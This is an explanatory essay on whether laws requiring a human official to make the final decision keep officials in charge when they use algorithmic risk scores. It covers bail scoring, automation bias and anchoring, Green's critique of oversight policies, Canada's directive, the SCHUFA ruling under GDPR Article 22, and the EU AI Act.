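# Human Final Decisions in Data-Driven Government: Whether They Keep Officials in Charge

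## What it means for an official to make the final decision

Courts, welfare agencies, police forces and child-protection services in many countries use software to advise officials about individual people. The advice is often a risk score, a number or band that estimates from records of past cases how likely a person is to do or suffer something. Governments often require a human official to make the final decision. This requirement is a final-decision mandate. Lawmakers rely on it to catch the software's mistakes and to keep a person answerable for the decision.

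To tell whether an official makes the final decision, we need to know whether the official still judges the case after seeing the score, and who made the judgements built into that score. Somebody chose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold, meaning the score above which an agency flags, investigates or refuses a case. An official could think hard about every file and still be working within choices that others made years earlier. The worry is that the people who make these choices become a computational elite, who steer public decisions without being elected or having any duty to give legal reasons.

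### A bail case from data to outcome

Bail is a good place to see both problems. An American judge has to decide whether a person awaiting trial goes home, and on what conditions. Many judges see a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and that four states use statewide. Imagine a man of 24, arrested for burglary. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanour conviction, and a court date he missed fourteen months ago. People exercise judgement about him at each of these points, most of them long before his arrest:

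1. *What to predict.* APPR's *How the PSA Works* (APPR is Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool) lists three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. A missed hearing counts as a failure only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. An arrest counts whether or not a conviction follows. So the decisions of earlier judges and police officers are already inside the thing the tool predicts.
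2. *Which data.* The developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. They could observe only how released people behaved. Nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done.
3. *Which factors, and how heavily.* The developers kept nine, covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past missed hearings. Four of them feed the failure-to-appear score, and the man has three of those four. Each factor earns points according to the strength of its statistical link with the outcome, and the totals convert to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is worst. Suppose he gets a 4 for failure to appear and a 4 for new arrest. His job, family and housing play no part.
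4. *What a 4 leads to.* The PSA itself recommends nothing. A local committee, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, draws up a grid that matches each pair of scores to a presumed level of supervision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* concedes that a court new to the tool must fill in this grid before it knows its own failure rates. Say that the box for two 4s reads "monthly check-ins".
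5. *How to show it.* APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to express scores as a likelihood of success, not failure. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a judge may well not react the same way.
6. *What to do with this man.* The judge first decides, under state law, whether to release him at all; the grid matters only after that. She can also weigh the strength of the evidence, his circumstances, and what the lawyers and any victim tell her. She orders the check-ins, or something else.
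7. *What counts as the result.* He turns up or he doesn't. If he doesn't, another official decides whether to issue a warrant, and so whether he becomes a failure in the data that the court later uses to check the tool.

The PSA is fairly open, since anyone can look up its factors and points, but the judge at step 6 sees almost nothing of steps 1 to 4 except two digits. Some of what she doesn't see is a value judgment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that no amount of data can settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high". That depends on how many people it is acceptable to restrain needlessly to stop one who would reoffend.

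The data used to train a model can also be misleading. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how police who concentrate on one neighbourhood will record more crime there, so a model trained on their records reproduces the pattern as if it were a fact about the residents. A judge cannot correct for this by examining an individual defendant more closely.

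### Why officials have discretion and owe reasons

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose among outcomes based on the individual case. *Street-level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Lipsky, is the classic account of why frontline officials have so much of it. Teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges deal directly with the public, with limited time and heavy caseloads, and no set of rules anticipates every case. The routines they develop to cope become the policy that citizens experience, so in Lipsky's account policy is made "in the crowded offices" as much as in legislatures.

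Lipsky saw a tension in this arrangement, because such officials must treat like cases alike, which calls for rules, but must also respond to the person in front of them, which calls for departures from rules. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses this "essential paradox" to explain why governments want both scores and human judgement. Scores offer consistency, while officials can consider what the scores leave out, so requiring an official to make the final decision seems to provide both.

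Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use three terms to compare a judge with a prediction tool. The tool works from recorded facts, *X*. The judge has *X* as well as information that no database holds, *U*, such as signs of remorse. But she is also influenced by noise, *ε*, such as the defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue. Her discretion improves decisions when *U* outweighs *ε*, which may often not be the case. In one study they review, by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. An older study found that judges who said they weighed many factors in setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. So the judge whom a score supposedly displaces was sometimes already following someone else's advice.

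Officials who have discretion are usually expected to give reasons. The person affected can't predict a discretionary decision by reading the rule, and needs to know the reasons for it in order to contest it. An appeal court needs them too, and writing them down can help the official notice when there are none. Green counts the lack of notice, and of any real means to inspect and challenge a decision, among the main threats that automation poses to due process. A score of 4 shows how often people with similar records missed court. It might support a reason for monthly check-ins, but it doesn't explain why a particular defendant needs them, and APPR itself insists that judges must base decisions on the law and all the evidence.

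### Advice, automation and the rubber stamp

Software can play three different roles in the man's order. The court's computer might issue the check-ins based on the two 4s, with no judge involved. That is a solely automated decision, which European data-protection law puts in a special category. Alternatively, the judge might read the scores along with the file, hear the lawyers, and then decide. Or she might sign forty forms in a morning with "monthly check-ins" already printed on them, without opening a file.

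A decision that an official merely signs is a problem because it looks the same on paper as one the official has considered. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. A final-decision mandate that requires only a human signature allows this. Laws that require *meaningful* human involvement try to exclude it, but someone must then decide what "meaningful" requires.

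These laws are meant to provide human oversight, which Green defines as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its output on a particular case. Green contrasts this with institutional oversight, where an agency must publicly justify a system and get it approved before anyone uses it. In the bail case, human oversight happens at step 6, and only institutional oversight applies to steps 1 to 4.

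### How a score can move a judge who is trying to decide

Even if the judge is conscientious and opens the file, the score can still affect her in several ways, which people tend to lump together as "over-reliance".

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen, even when they try to judge independently. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Everyone could see that the number was random, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Some movement towards a risk score is reasonable because the score is supposed to carry information,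 but the wheel experiment shows that people move towards a number even when they have no reason to. In the bail case, the judge who would have considered the man fairly low risk sees the 4, tries to set it aside, reads the whole file, and ends up considering him a medium risk.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and miss its errors despite having evidence against it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students working without one. Psychologists call these omission errors. On six other occasions the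 aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students made what are called commission errors by following it 3.92 times on average. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89% correct responses against 84%. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would not find the new errors the aid had introduced.

A judge makes a commission error if she orders check-ins because of the missed hearing even though a hospital letter in the file explains the absence. She could make an omission error in a domestic violence case, where APPR notes that the defendant's scores predict only general offending. If those scores are low and no violence flag appears, she may never look for the victim's statement.

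Deference means following the system's advice instead of one's own judgement, whether from trust, lack of time or fear of blame. Here the judge may have read the hospital letter and concluded that the check-ins are pointless. She orders them anyway, because she could be blamed if she departs from the grid and the defendant is arrested next week.

Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's existing beliefs about a person or group, and rejecting it when it does not. The judge accepts the 4 for this man, who comes from a district she distrusts, but rejects a 4 for a student who reminds her of her son. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers showed the same habit without the prejudice, following a mock policing system when it agreed with their professional intuition.

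These tendencies overlap, and one decision can involve several of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias. Findings from students in flight simulators may not apply to judges. Professional judges show anchoring in experiments with written cases, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence so far that judges over-rely on risk scores in court. Some officials make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, as being as great a threat to good decisions as automation bias.

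### Why one remedy will not do

The distinctions matter because a cure for one of these problems can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

One way to counter anchoring is to have the official commit to a view before seeing the score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, and took no longer over the task. But they agreed less whether or not the AI was right, and since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, some of the added disagreement was error. They also rarely revised their provisional diagnoses, which suggests that a first opinion can itself become an anchor.

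Reordering does little to help a judge who fails to notice the hospital letter. Training might help somewhat. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that working in pairs reduced neither. Perhaps this is because people can learn to double-check an instruction, but an omission error starts when there is nothing to check. Accountability might also help, since people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly, according to *Computer Says No* (2021).

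The effect of accountability depends on what officials have to account for. If a judge has to explain only her overrides (decisions that depart from the grid's recommendation), more accountability means more deference. The deferring judge needs time and some assurance that a reasoned override won't be held against her. Training her to spot errors wouldn't address the problem, because she has already spotted the error. But the same assurance also gives the selectively adhering judge more freedom to choose which recommendations she follows. Detecting her selectivity requires comparing overrides across groups of defendants with the same score, because each decision may look sensible on its own. Alberdi et al. (2009) criticize the term "over-reliance" for encouraging agencies to turn to training or new procedures without asking which mechanism is at work.

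### Measuring how far the number moved someone

Researchers have a standard measure of influence, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an official first puts a person's risk at 30 out of 100, sees a score of 70, and settles on 54, the official has moved 24 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the score, so the weight is 24/40 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the estimate, and a weight of 1 means the official fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means the official moved away from the advice, perhaps out of distrust. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

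A weight of 0.6 is higher than the figures Rosbach and colleagues report. They found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk averaged about 0.54. They also give 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-meant, independent advice. These comparisons don't show that the official was wrong to move 24 points, because 0.6 is too low if the tool is much more accurate than the official. Published weights also depend on how they are calculated. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), averaging each participant's weights gave 0.38 for a company's AI, while a pooled fit, which gives more influence to rounds where forecast and advice were far apart, gave 0.65 for the same AI.

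The larger difficulty is that the method requires a first estimate. It comes from a set-up, described in *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. A judge who finds the score at the top of the file never makes the first one. Suppose we know only that the score was 70 and the official's final estimate was 54. If the official would have said 30 without the score, the weight is 24/40, or 0.6. If the official would have said 50, the weight is 4/20, or 0.2. It would be zero for a first estimate of 54 and −0.6 for one of 60. The same two numbers therefore fit both an official whom the score swayed heavily and one who pushed back against it.

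Agencies that show officials the score first can still measure the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the recommendation. But this rate does not show why officials follow the recommendation in the other cases. A judge who follows it 95% of the time may be deferring to it or may simply agree with it. Distinguishing the two requires asking officials for an estimate before they see the score, or comparing their decisions with those in similar cases where no score appeared.

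## Forty-one policies that require human oversight, and the argument against them

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and none required an agency to test officials and the tool together before adopting it. The policies rest on the assumption that human oversight works. Green argues that it mostly doesn't, and that requiring it anyway does harm.

### What the policies ask for

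Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, read academic work and news about regulation, and looked up manuals, policies and court rulings on two contested American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green kept every document that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm, identified the central principle of each, and sorted the documents into three groups based on their wording.

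The least demanding policies restrict solely automated decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", with exceptions. Many laws in this group also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Five of them, including Brazil's and Uganda's, allow fully automated decisions if the person affected gets certain protections, so they don't require human involvement before a decision is made.

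The next group stresses the official's discretion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that, for high-impact decisions, "the final decision must be made by a human". Most documents in this group come from the makers and users of American risk scores. The company behind COMPAS, a score that predicts rearrest, encourages staff to override it "as appropriate", and Allegheny County says its supervisors have "full discretion".

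The most demanding group of policies requires human involvement to be meaningful. A 2020 Washington State law lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". None of these policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Green infers that, for review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the tool's output.

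| Approach | Laws, passed or proposed | Official guidance | Documents on US risk scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress the official's discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require meaningful human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

Nearly all the laws are in the least demanding row. But the counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green did not draw a sample, and included ten of the documents because they concern tools already in dispute. Of the 20 laws in the top row, 11 are European: two EU instruments, and the laws of eight member states and the United Kingdom.

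### The argument, step by step

Green's case against these policies has five steps:

1. Governments adopt tools that they would not trust to decide alone, on the ground that an official will check the output.
2. Officials cannot reliably do this checking.
3. The errors, biases and rigidity that worried people in the first place therefore remain.
4. The promise of a check still quiets objections, so agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
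5. When a tool does harm, the official who failed to catch the mistake takes the blame, and the people who chose the tool escape it.

Green's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he defends for each of the three approaches in turn. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can get around the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. A right to ask for human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have hurt them.

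On Green's reading of the research, officials with real discretion do little better. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would release, and their overrides are often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Meaningful review is supposed to include the authority to disagree with a tool, which judges already have. Explanations of a tool's output are meant to help reviewers understand it, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Reviewers told to consider everything are still prone to automation bias, which persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Seeing a score can also change what officials attend to. In several experiments, including Green's own with Chen,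 it led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

All this stems from a mismatch that the psychologist Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which may be harder than making their own predictions.

Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that the human is only rubber-stamping. Green thinks this is backwards, because an agency should improve or stop using a tool that officials often need to override. If the tool leaves out a factor the decision depends on, the agency should fix it rather than hope that officials will give that factor the right weight.

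Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's faults. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it isn't allowed to change any. The criticism seems hasty, since a score could affect the outcome of close cases without determining any of them on its own, and Loomis's case may not have been close. But the ruling also depends on a judge knowing what the sentence would have been without the score, and people often fail to notice that automated advice has changed how they decide.

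### Who takes the blame

Green's example of blame-shifting comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, though the chief had also said that the system misidentified people 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but their superiors and the vendors had chosen to bring such a system into the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

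Austria's employment service has an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. The agency promoted it as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. This lets the agency credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the member of staff who had the last word when they don't. Green thinks this would be a problem even if human review worked well, because managers could still make someone else answer for the system they chose.

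### How strong the evidence was in 2022

The best-supported claim was that people often follow automated advice when it is wrong. Experiments in many fields had found this among experts as well as students. The evidence that explanations don't help was newer and came from a handful of experiments.

The findings from courts are harder to interpret. When judges depart from the scores, they mostly do so to detain people, but the findings don't establish that each departure was a mistake, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A judge may also be pursuing a goal that the score doesn't measure. The racial gap between defendants with equal scores is more troubling, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for it to appear so regularly.

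Much of the research also addresses a narrower question than the one governments face. If officials make a tool's predictions worse by overriding it, that is a reason to doubt the overrides, but it doesn't show that officials do worse with the tool than without it. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions. The evidence therefore supports not relying on officials to catch a tool's errors much more strongly than it supports denying them the tool.

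The claims about politics had less evidence. Green quotes agencies, vendors and courts citing human discretion to defend their tools, which is good evidence that they use the argument. We can only guess whether they would have dropped the tools without it. The Detroit case vividly illustrates the claim about blame, but it is only one case. Green does connect it with older research on accidents in which operators took the blame for badly designed systems.

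### What human review might still be good for

One reply is that catching some errors is better than catching none. Green cites a study of Allegheny County in which staff did override many erroneous scores. But to know whether review helps overall, an agency has to count both the errors officials correct and the correct results they overturn. Suppose a tool gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. An official who corrects 30 of the 100 errors but overturns 40 of the correct results leaves 890 right. The review might still be worthwhile if the 30 corrections kept families from wrongly losing their income and the 40 mistakes led only to small overpayments.

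Human review also gives people someone to appeal to, and Green's evidence seems less damaging to this argument for it. Most of that evidence concerns officials who must notice an error unprompted. Someone who appeals tells the reviewer where to look and may bring a document that the tool never had. This makes the reviewer's task easier, though the reviewer can still defer to the original score. Green's objection that some people lack the knowledge or means to appeal still applies, which suggests that officials should make the first decision carefully even when people can appeal it.

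Human oversight can also be defended as a matter of respect, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. Green acknowledges research in which people found algorithmic decisions dehumanising, and a philosophical argument that justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. A person may reasonably want someone to listen before the state takes their child or their liberty, even if listening seldom changes the result. But this argument supports review by an official who has time to listen and power to act, not just an official's signature on a prepared form.

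Better design might narrow the gap. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), says that how well oversight works depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented, and wants more formal and robust checks where the risk to people is high. Green doesn't deny that design can help, and lists ideas worth testing, such as asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green differs from the EDPS on the burden of proof, and would presume that human review fails until an agency shows otherwise.

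### Green's alternative: approval before use

Green's proposal for institutional oversight starts with a written report in which the agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and Green points to campaigns against police facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the justification depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Trusting a tool requires tests on the actual task, access to the source code and training data, and a higher standard where mistakes do more harm.

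If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency can leave most of the decision to the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In the mixed cases, humans decide alone by default, and the agency may add the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Bail calls for a lot of discretion, so even if the Public Safety Assessment predicts well, a court would have to show that judges decide better with it.

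The report must also contain evidence that the planned human review works. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

The agency then publishes the report and waits for approval. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's consent before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, his model is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, and explains how it responded to them in the final rule.

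These two models give the final decision to different bodies. A council can refuse a tool, whereas under notice and comment the agency that wants the tool also makes the final choice, and courts check afterwards whether it took the comments seriously. But councillors may have neither the time nor the expertise to question an agency's experiments, and could come to approve its reports as routinely as a busy judge signs printed orders. Green's argument would then apply to the council's approval too, because a weak check would make a bad tool look respectable.

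The cost of testing is also a problem, and Green doesn't estimate it. An online experiment may be cheap, but taking judges or social workers away from their cases is expensive. Small agencies would want to use larger agencies' results, but Green notes that practitioners' responses depend on local details and change over time, which limits how well results from one agency apply to another. The proposal could therefore keep useful tools from the agencies least able to pay for the tests. Green would probably accept some of that, since the present arrangement puts the risk of untested tools on the people they are used on. Even with a weak approving body, the proposal would put the names of those who chose the tool on a public document before anything goes wrong.

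### Canada's directive as a partial trial

Canada has moved partway towards this model while keeping its final-decision mandate. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes clear that the directive covers a score or summary shown to an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't escape the rules by adding a human, as it might under a law limited to solely automated decisions. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and systems from before April 2020 that haven't been significantly modified.

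How much human involvement a decision needs depends on a questionnaire that the department itself fills in. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and sorts systems into four levels. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15%.

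This deduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. The deduction reduces its score to 80.75 points, or 48%, which is Level II. Before 2025, the directive required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV and allowed decisions without direct human involvement at lower levels. Good answers about consultation, data quality and privacy could therefore remove the requirement for a human to decide, and few of the people affected will have heard of the threshold.

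The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the risk questions, a department that knows little about its system can therefore score lower than one that has investigated its system and found problems. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing.

Systems at Level II and above also need peer review. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department commissioning the review selects the reviewers. They may be academics or government experts, and the pre-2025 directive also allowed a contracted vendor with relevant expertise. Under that version, the department's own deputy head approved Level III systems, and only Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Neither the reviews nor the approvals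 include a vote by the public or an elected assembly.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the improvements. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it circulated beforehand, kept the human final decision at the two highest levels and added that humans must review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness". The draft would also have required departments to record human overrides and use them, along with complaints, to find and correct problems.

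Recording overrides would give Canada some of the monitoring that Green wants. The draft also called for testing the data and the model before launch, but not for testing whether officers can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### American rules since the survey

The US federal government has adopted a similar policy, with less publicity and more room for exceptions. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular system by giving written reasons.

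California has specified some of the skills a human reviewer must have, but for businesses, not public agencies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) explains that under rules completed in September 2025, a company may avoid some duties to consumers if a qualified person reviews its automated decisions. The reviewer must be able to analyse the system's output and know how to interpret and use it, and the oversight must be substantive and documented. Several policies in Green's most demanding group already called for reviewers who could interpret a tool's output and had the authority to override it. California's exemption also gives companies a reason to appoint a reviewer just to qualify for it, and a regulator would need to look at how the reviewer handles real cases to tell whether the oversight is substantive.

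## European and British law on automated decisions

European law has restricted solely automated decisions since a directive of 1995, and the present rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist that a human step in, put their side of the story, and contest the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". (Police and criminal courts fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.)

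Because of the word "solely", the ban and the special safeguards may not apply if an official takes part in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Yet Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. Someone refused a benefit by a computer may be entitled to a human review and an account of how the system works, but may lose both entitlements under Article 22 if an official makes the refusal after ten seconds with the same computer's score. Green's critique warned about this way of avoiding the safeguards.

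In guidelines they finished in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who isn't allowed to disagree doesn't meet this standard. The standard is less useful against an official who can disagree but never does, because a regulator would have to find out how the official actually handles files.

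### When the score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA computes the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to banks. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

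The Court found that Article 22 applied to the score, in three steps:

1. *Was there a decision?* The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about someone.
2. *Was it solely automated?* Nobody disputed this, because software had computed the score.
3. *Did it affect the person significantly?* The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that this was enough.

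The Court treated the score as the decision, so it had to ask whether a human took part in computing the score, and none did. A bank employee's later actions mattered only as evidence of the score's effect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes the judgment the same way, saying that people at the banks may well have been involved but followed the scores in almost every case.

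The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would let everyone avoid Article 22. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it made no decision. The bank made the decision but generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have asked both for an explanation and received none. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An agency that produces such a score breaks the law unless an exception applies.

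### A public office that nearly always follows a score

Suppose a company sells a city housing office a score that predicts which applicants will fall behind on rent. The office handles 10,000 applications a year, and the score marks 500 of them as high risk. Officials refuse 480 of those 500. They also refuse 1,500 of the other 9,500, for ordinary reasons such as income or missing documents.

If we treat a high-risk mark as advice to refuse and its absence as advice to accept, officials followed the advice in 8,480 cases and overrode it in about 15%. The finding in SCHUFA was about what happens to people with bad scores, and here officials refuse 96% of them. An agency could therefore cite its overall override rate as proof that its staff think for themselves, even though that rate does not show how often people with bad scores are refused, which matters most under the judgment.

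On that figure a court could well treat the score as the decision, and the office would then need an exception. It could hardly rely on consent, since people who need housing aren't free to say no, so it would probably need a law authorising the practice. According to the CJEU, such a law must require sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and must let people obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Governments can pass laws like this, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. So SCHUFA wouldn't necessarily stop the office from following the score, but legislators would have to authorise the practice, and people could see and debate that choice.

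Applying the judgment to government requires caution, though. The Court stressed that three parties were involved. An office that computes its own scores has both the information and the power to decide, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. A judge might then treat the official's refusal as the decision and ask the older question of whether the official's involvement was real. The effect may also be less obvious when a high score leads to an investigation rather than a refusal.

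The judgment also sets no numerical threshold for how strongly the official must rely on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. A finding that officials followed the score in 96% of cases looks close to SCHUFA, but a finding of 70% might not be. The office has the records to calculate this figure, while an applicant sees only one refusal. Polish job centres would be an easier case because researchers later obtained figures showing that clerks rarely changed the category their software assigned to an unemployed person.

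The reasoning in SCHUFA also doesn't distinguish between officials who defer to a score and those who independently agree with it. This helps applicants, who don't have to prove why an official followed the score, but it could also bring a careful office with an accurate tool under Article 22. An office that wanted to stay outside Article 22 could accept a few dozen more high-risk applicants without reviewing the rest any more carefully.

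The European Commission proposed revising Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the revision would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position in October 2026, ahead of negotiations with the European Parliament. Article 22 and the SCHUFA reading of it stand until those negotiations finish.

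### What the AI Act asks for, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A provider (the developer or seller) can sometimes argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as a personal risk score does.

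Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations to humans who decide. Laws seldom mention psychological biases, and automation bias is the one most relevant to a rule that a human must make the final decision.

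The authority that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how human oversight will work. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

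*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a study of the clause, argues that this division of duties is lopsided. The awareness duty falls on the provider, although the causes of automation bias include the system's design and the context of its use. For example, a provider's manual might explain over-reliance well, but the housing office using the system might give caseworkers four minutes per file and require a written explanation only when they override the score. Those conditions would make over-reliance worse, even though the caseworkers had been warned about it. One could argue that the office has broken its duty to provide "support", but the Act doesn't settle this because it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

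Awareness is also a weak requirement, because training did not change the rate of omission errors. A caseworker can know about automation bias and still miss the hospital letter. An authority could measure oversight directly by adding files with known wrong recommendations to the ordinary workload and counting how many its staff catch. Article 14 does not require such a test or set an error rate above which oversight fails. A regulator would probably struggle to prove that an official had not been enabled to remain aware of automation bias.

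The Act is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The separation probably matters, since working in pairs didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, where partners could rely on each other. National or EU lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, and those are the areas where public bodies are likely to want facial recognition most.

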